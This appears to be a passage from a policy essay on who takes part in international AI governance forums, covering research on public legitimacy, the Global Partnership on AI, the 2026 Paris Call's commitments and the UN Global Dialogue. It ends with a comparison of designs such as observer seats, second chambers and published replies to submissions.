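Deciding who should speak for civil society is also hard. SaferAI, for example, works on large-scale risks from advanced models, while the Global South Alliance wants the UN to look beyond the "AI safety" of past summits and deal with harms that people already suffer, such as exploitative data work, so one seat could not represent both. The groups best able to fill a seat are often those that can afford flights and full-time policy staff, and some policy organisations are partly funded by the companies under discussion. The Brookings Institution, which published Tanner and colleagues' account of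 the 2026 summits, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A forum could reasonably ask every participating organisation to disclose its funders.

### Public acceptance and the opening of international organisations

Supporters of wider participation often say it makes decisions more legitimate. This can mean that the public has a right to be heard, which no survey can test, or that people are more willing to accept the decisions, which researchers have tested several times.

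In survey experiments published in 2013 as *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that civil-society involvement raised the perceived legitimacy of climate governance. Researchers running such experiments randomly vary what people read about a negotiation, such as whether civil-society groups took part, and then ask them to judge it. A difference between the groups' average answers therefore shows the effect of the description. A later experiment in China, which Bernauer and Gampfer ran with Tianguang Meng and Yu-Sung Su, also pointed to greater public support, even though China's government gives such groups much less freedom to operate.

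Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Tallberg broadened the test in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019). They surveyed people in four countries in different regions about organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate. Both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved affected how legitimate people thought it was. A forum therefore can't rely on an open process to make up for poor results. A wider range of qualities mattered in economic governance than in security or climate. Since AI raises both economic and security questions, the climate results may not apply well to it.

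These experiments also draw participants' attention to a detail that most of them would otherwise never notice. Few voters could say who attends a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Civil-society involvement will affect public opinion mainly when journalists or campaigners make an issue of it, and they are more likely to do so when somebody has been excluded.

Taking part in an international body doesn't necessarily improve participants' opinion of it either. In *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?* (2015), Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg asked stakeholder organisations how democratic they thought various international bodies were. Greater involvement did not lead the organisations to see these bodies as more democratic. This may be because people who attend meetings learn how little influence they have.

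In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and colleagues analysed data they had compiled on formal access to 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Access grew in every region and subject area they studied. Three factors explained most of the variation: how much an organisation needed outsiders' resources, how democratic its members were, and how worried states were about their sovereignty. Public opinion does not seem to be the main reason governments let outsiders in. The researchers thought earlier work had exaggerated the importance of a new norm of participation because it had concentrated on the organisations that had opened up.

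AI forums fit this pattern fairly well. The Paris meeting needed developers to carry out its promises, and it let companies sign. The US–China dialogue gives outsiders no formal role. It deals with military decisions, and one of the two governments tightly restricts independent groups. If the pattern holds, governments will invite companies when they need something from them, and civil-society groups will have to rely more on sympathetic democracies.

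### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments had already tried pairing a council of ministers with a body of outside experts. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States, India and the European Union. Experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Some also sat with government representatives on a steering committee, but the ministers' council kept control of the partnership's overall direction.

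The expert groups did produce usable ideas. In 2023 Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, working through a GPAI project, proposed requiring companies to provide a reliable way to detect a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to mark such output so that software can recognise it. Many others were asking for similar rules, so GPAI deserves only part of the credit.

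The design of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) protected the experts' independence and the ministers' authority, but it did not require governments to answer the experts' reports and gave ministers little reason to read them. It is hard to name many decisions that followed from the reports. The experts also overlapped with another network of AI specialists that the OECD ran from the same city as GPAI's secretariat. In July 2024 governments merged GPAI into the OECD's work on AI, forming a partnership with 44 member countries. Governments continued to make the decisions, with the experts advising them.

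### The Paris Call

The declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, also known as the Paris Call, gave companies a more prominent place. Sources disagree on who signed it. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), relying on the Canadian government's announcement, lists six states, ten companies and four other organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri), which would mean that civil society signed too.

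The three extra states on the Dutch list are Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan listed their leaders as participants in the meeting but not as signatories. The Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories, or the three may have joined within a day. The extra company on the Canadian list is Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

The signatories made different promises according to their roles, and many of these come with a qualification.

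| Who | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Support testing by independent evaluators | Where "appropriate and proportionate", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Developers | Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | For concerns raised on reasonable grounds |
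| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders | They "recognize the need" to do so |
| All | Share warnings of serious incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The developers' most valuable promise is that they will be able to shut down a model during training and internal use, because customers and outside testers would not normally see it at that stage. A group of governments could have demanded this, but only the developers can do it. Developers also promised clear internal responsibilities and independent oversight.

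Some of the wording may reflect what companies gained by taking part. Developers acknowledged the risk that people will remove the safeguards from downloadable models, but in the same clause they stressed the importance of preserving the benefits of releasing them. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both signed, and both release such models, so the wording suits them. It would also suit a government that wants its own industry to have cheap models, so it doesn't prove that the companies wrote the clause. Civil-society signatories got no separate task, although the common framework for testing and risk management gives researchers a role.

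The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. The criticism is fair because there is no agreed limit on risk. A company could test a model, find that it helps with cyber attacks, disclose this and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word.

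The signatories did promise strict compliance with safety standards that the competent national authorities set or recognise. This could give the declaration some force in a country that has such standards, but most of that force would come from the law. The declaration makes "policy makers, researchers and developers" jointly responsible for the common framework, but sets no deadline and puts no named body in charge. Joint commitments like this blur responsibility, because each group can blame the other two if the framework hasn't appeared by next November.

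### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue included many more outsiders but asked less of them. The July 2026 session in Geneva drew over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reported that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share.

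The submissions are the best available evidence that excluding outsiders can change an AI forum's agenda. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. A meeting of governments alone would probably have started with capacity-building.

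The ranking does not necessarily show which theme respondents considered most urgent, however. The UN's questionnaire let them choose up to four of seven themes, so a government could pick both capacity-building and safety, and a theme could come first because more respondents included it. Most UN members are also developing countries, which have an obvious need for computing power and training. If only the G7 governments had answered, they might well have put safety first.

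"Safety" also covers several different concerns. The Global South Alliance chose safety as one of its four themes, along with human rights, the wider effects of AI and compatibility between national rules. It left out capacity-building, even though it represents groups in the countries that would benefit. It defined trustworthy AI as including democratic oversight and public accountability, so its choice of safety was not a vote for more testing of frontier models.

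The result can also depend on how organisers weight the replies. Suppose 100 governments and 400 other organisations name their priorities. Capacity-building is named by 80% of the governments and 55% of the others, and safety by 55% of the governments and 75% of the others. If every reply counts equally, safety wins by 355 to 300. If each group gets half the weight, capacity-building wins by 67.5% to 65%. A forum that invites submissions without setting the weights in advance leaves that choice to whoever writes the summary.

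The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified in their summary. One is that AI holds promise, as long as countries weigh the risks and build capacity. The others concern gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Capacity appears in two of the four areas, and no area is devoted to the safety of advanced systems. The summary may be accurate, since the co-chairs were reporting where views converged rather than which subjects were most popular. Still, the four areas look more like the governments' ranking of subjects than everyone else's.

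The organisers also planned for each of the four themes to have one chair from a government and one from outside, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. In theory, an outside chair can call on a speaker whom governments would rather not hear or return to a question they have avoided. It is unclear how much of this power the outside chairs had in Geneva. The United Nations' letter announcing the selection, *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called them "co-leads". Afterwards, five civil-society coalitions referred to "co-facilitators" and asked the UN to explain the role more clearly.

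The coalitions' account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), praised the co-chairs but found few opportunities for governments and outsiders to talk directly. The coalitions also wanted more help with visas and firm confirmation for speakers once they were on the list. Lack of time was part of the difficulty. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows a two-hour plenary for governments on the first morning and a one-hour multistakeholder session. Equal shares would have given each delegation about 44 seconds in the plenary and each of 1,000 organisations less than four seconds in the multistakeholder session.

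Aneja and Gupta argued that putting officials, executives and campaigners in the same room does not remove the differences in power between them, and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. More time would not have solved these larger problems. An outsider who can speak in a forum that decides nothing may have less influence than one who gets a short meeting with a G7 negotiator. Companies can usually arrange such a meeting, so the Dialogue probably matters more to civil-society groups and poorer countries.

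### Designs between a closed door and a full seat

Governments can give outsiders some of the benefits of a seat while keeping the final decision.

| Design | What outsiders gain | What governments keep |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seats | A chance to hear the argument and respond before the text is final | The decision, and usually control over who speaks |
| Second chamber | A collective position and an official channel for presenting it | The decision, and their own meetings |
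| Open and closed sessions | Knowledge of each side's opening position and of the final text | Private bargaining |
| Published reply to submissions | Reasons for what governments accepted or rejected | Complete control of the room and the text |

Observer seats would have been enough to catch a mistake like the one in the Wassenaar controls, provided observers saw the final wording. They work badly when a single government can block an observer, as happened in the UN cyber talks. Company observers should attend fewer sessions than civil-society observers, because companies have more to gain from hearing about rivals' incidents and future rules.

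A second chamber lets outsiders settle some of their differences before governments decide. GPAI's expert groups came close to this, and the G7's Partners' Community is a looser version. The UN's Committee on World Food Security goes further. Since a 2009 reform, civil-society groups and companies have each had their own organised channel for speaking in the committee's debates and proposing wording, though only governments decide. Keeping the channels separate stops well-funded companies from speaking for campaigners, but each side has to choose its own representatives and can struggle to agree on them. An AI forum could improve on GPAI by requiring ministers to respond within, say, three months to anything that two-thirds of a chamber had approved.

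With a mixture of open and closed sessions, governments would state their positions publicly, bargain in private and return to explain the result. This would preserve much of the benefit that Stasavage found in secrecy, because negotiators could still make concessions without an audience. Voters would know their government's opening and final positions, but not what it got in return for any concessions. The danger is that ministers would read out prepared speeches in the open sessions and save everything of interest for the closed ones.

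A published reply is the only one of these designs that suits almost any forum, including talks between rivals. In April 2026, 32 organisations asked for one in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requesting reports on how the organisers had dealt with contributions and where people still disagreed. If an official spent 20 minutes on each of 1,500 submissions, the job would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. Grouping similar submissions would reduce this, and AI tools could do much of the sorting. Officials would still have to give honest reasons instead of just saying they had noted a comment.

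The 32 organisations also asked for at least half of the speaking time for non-government participants, background papers seven working days in advance, and help with travel costs. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested explicit targets for balanced participation. Funding and visas may help a small organisation in Nairobi or Dhaka more than any formal right would, though they would make little difference to OpenAI.

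The UN can try some of these ideas when the Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its next co-chairs. They could publish a reply to the submissions without asking governments to give up any control over the outcome. This may be their only chance, because the Dialogue's current mandate covers no sessions after that one.
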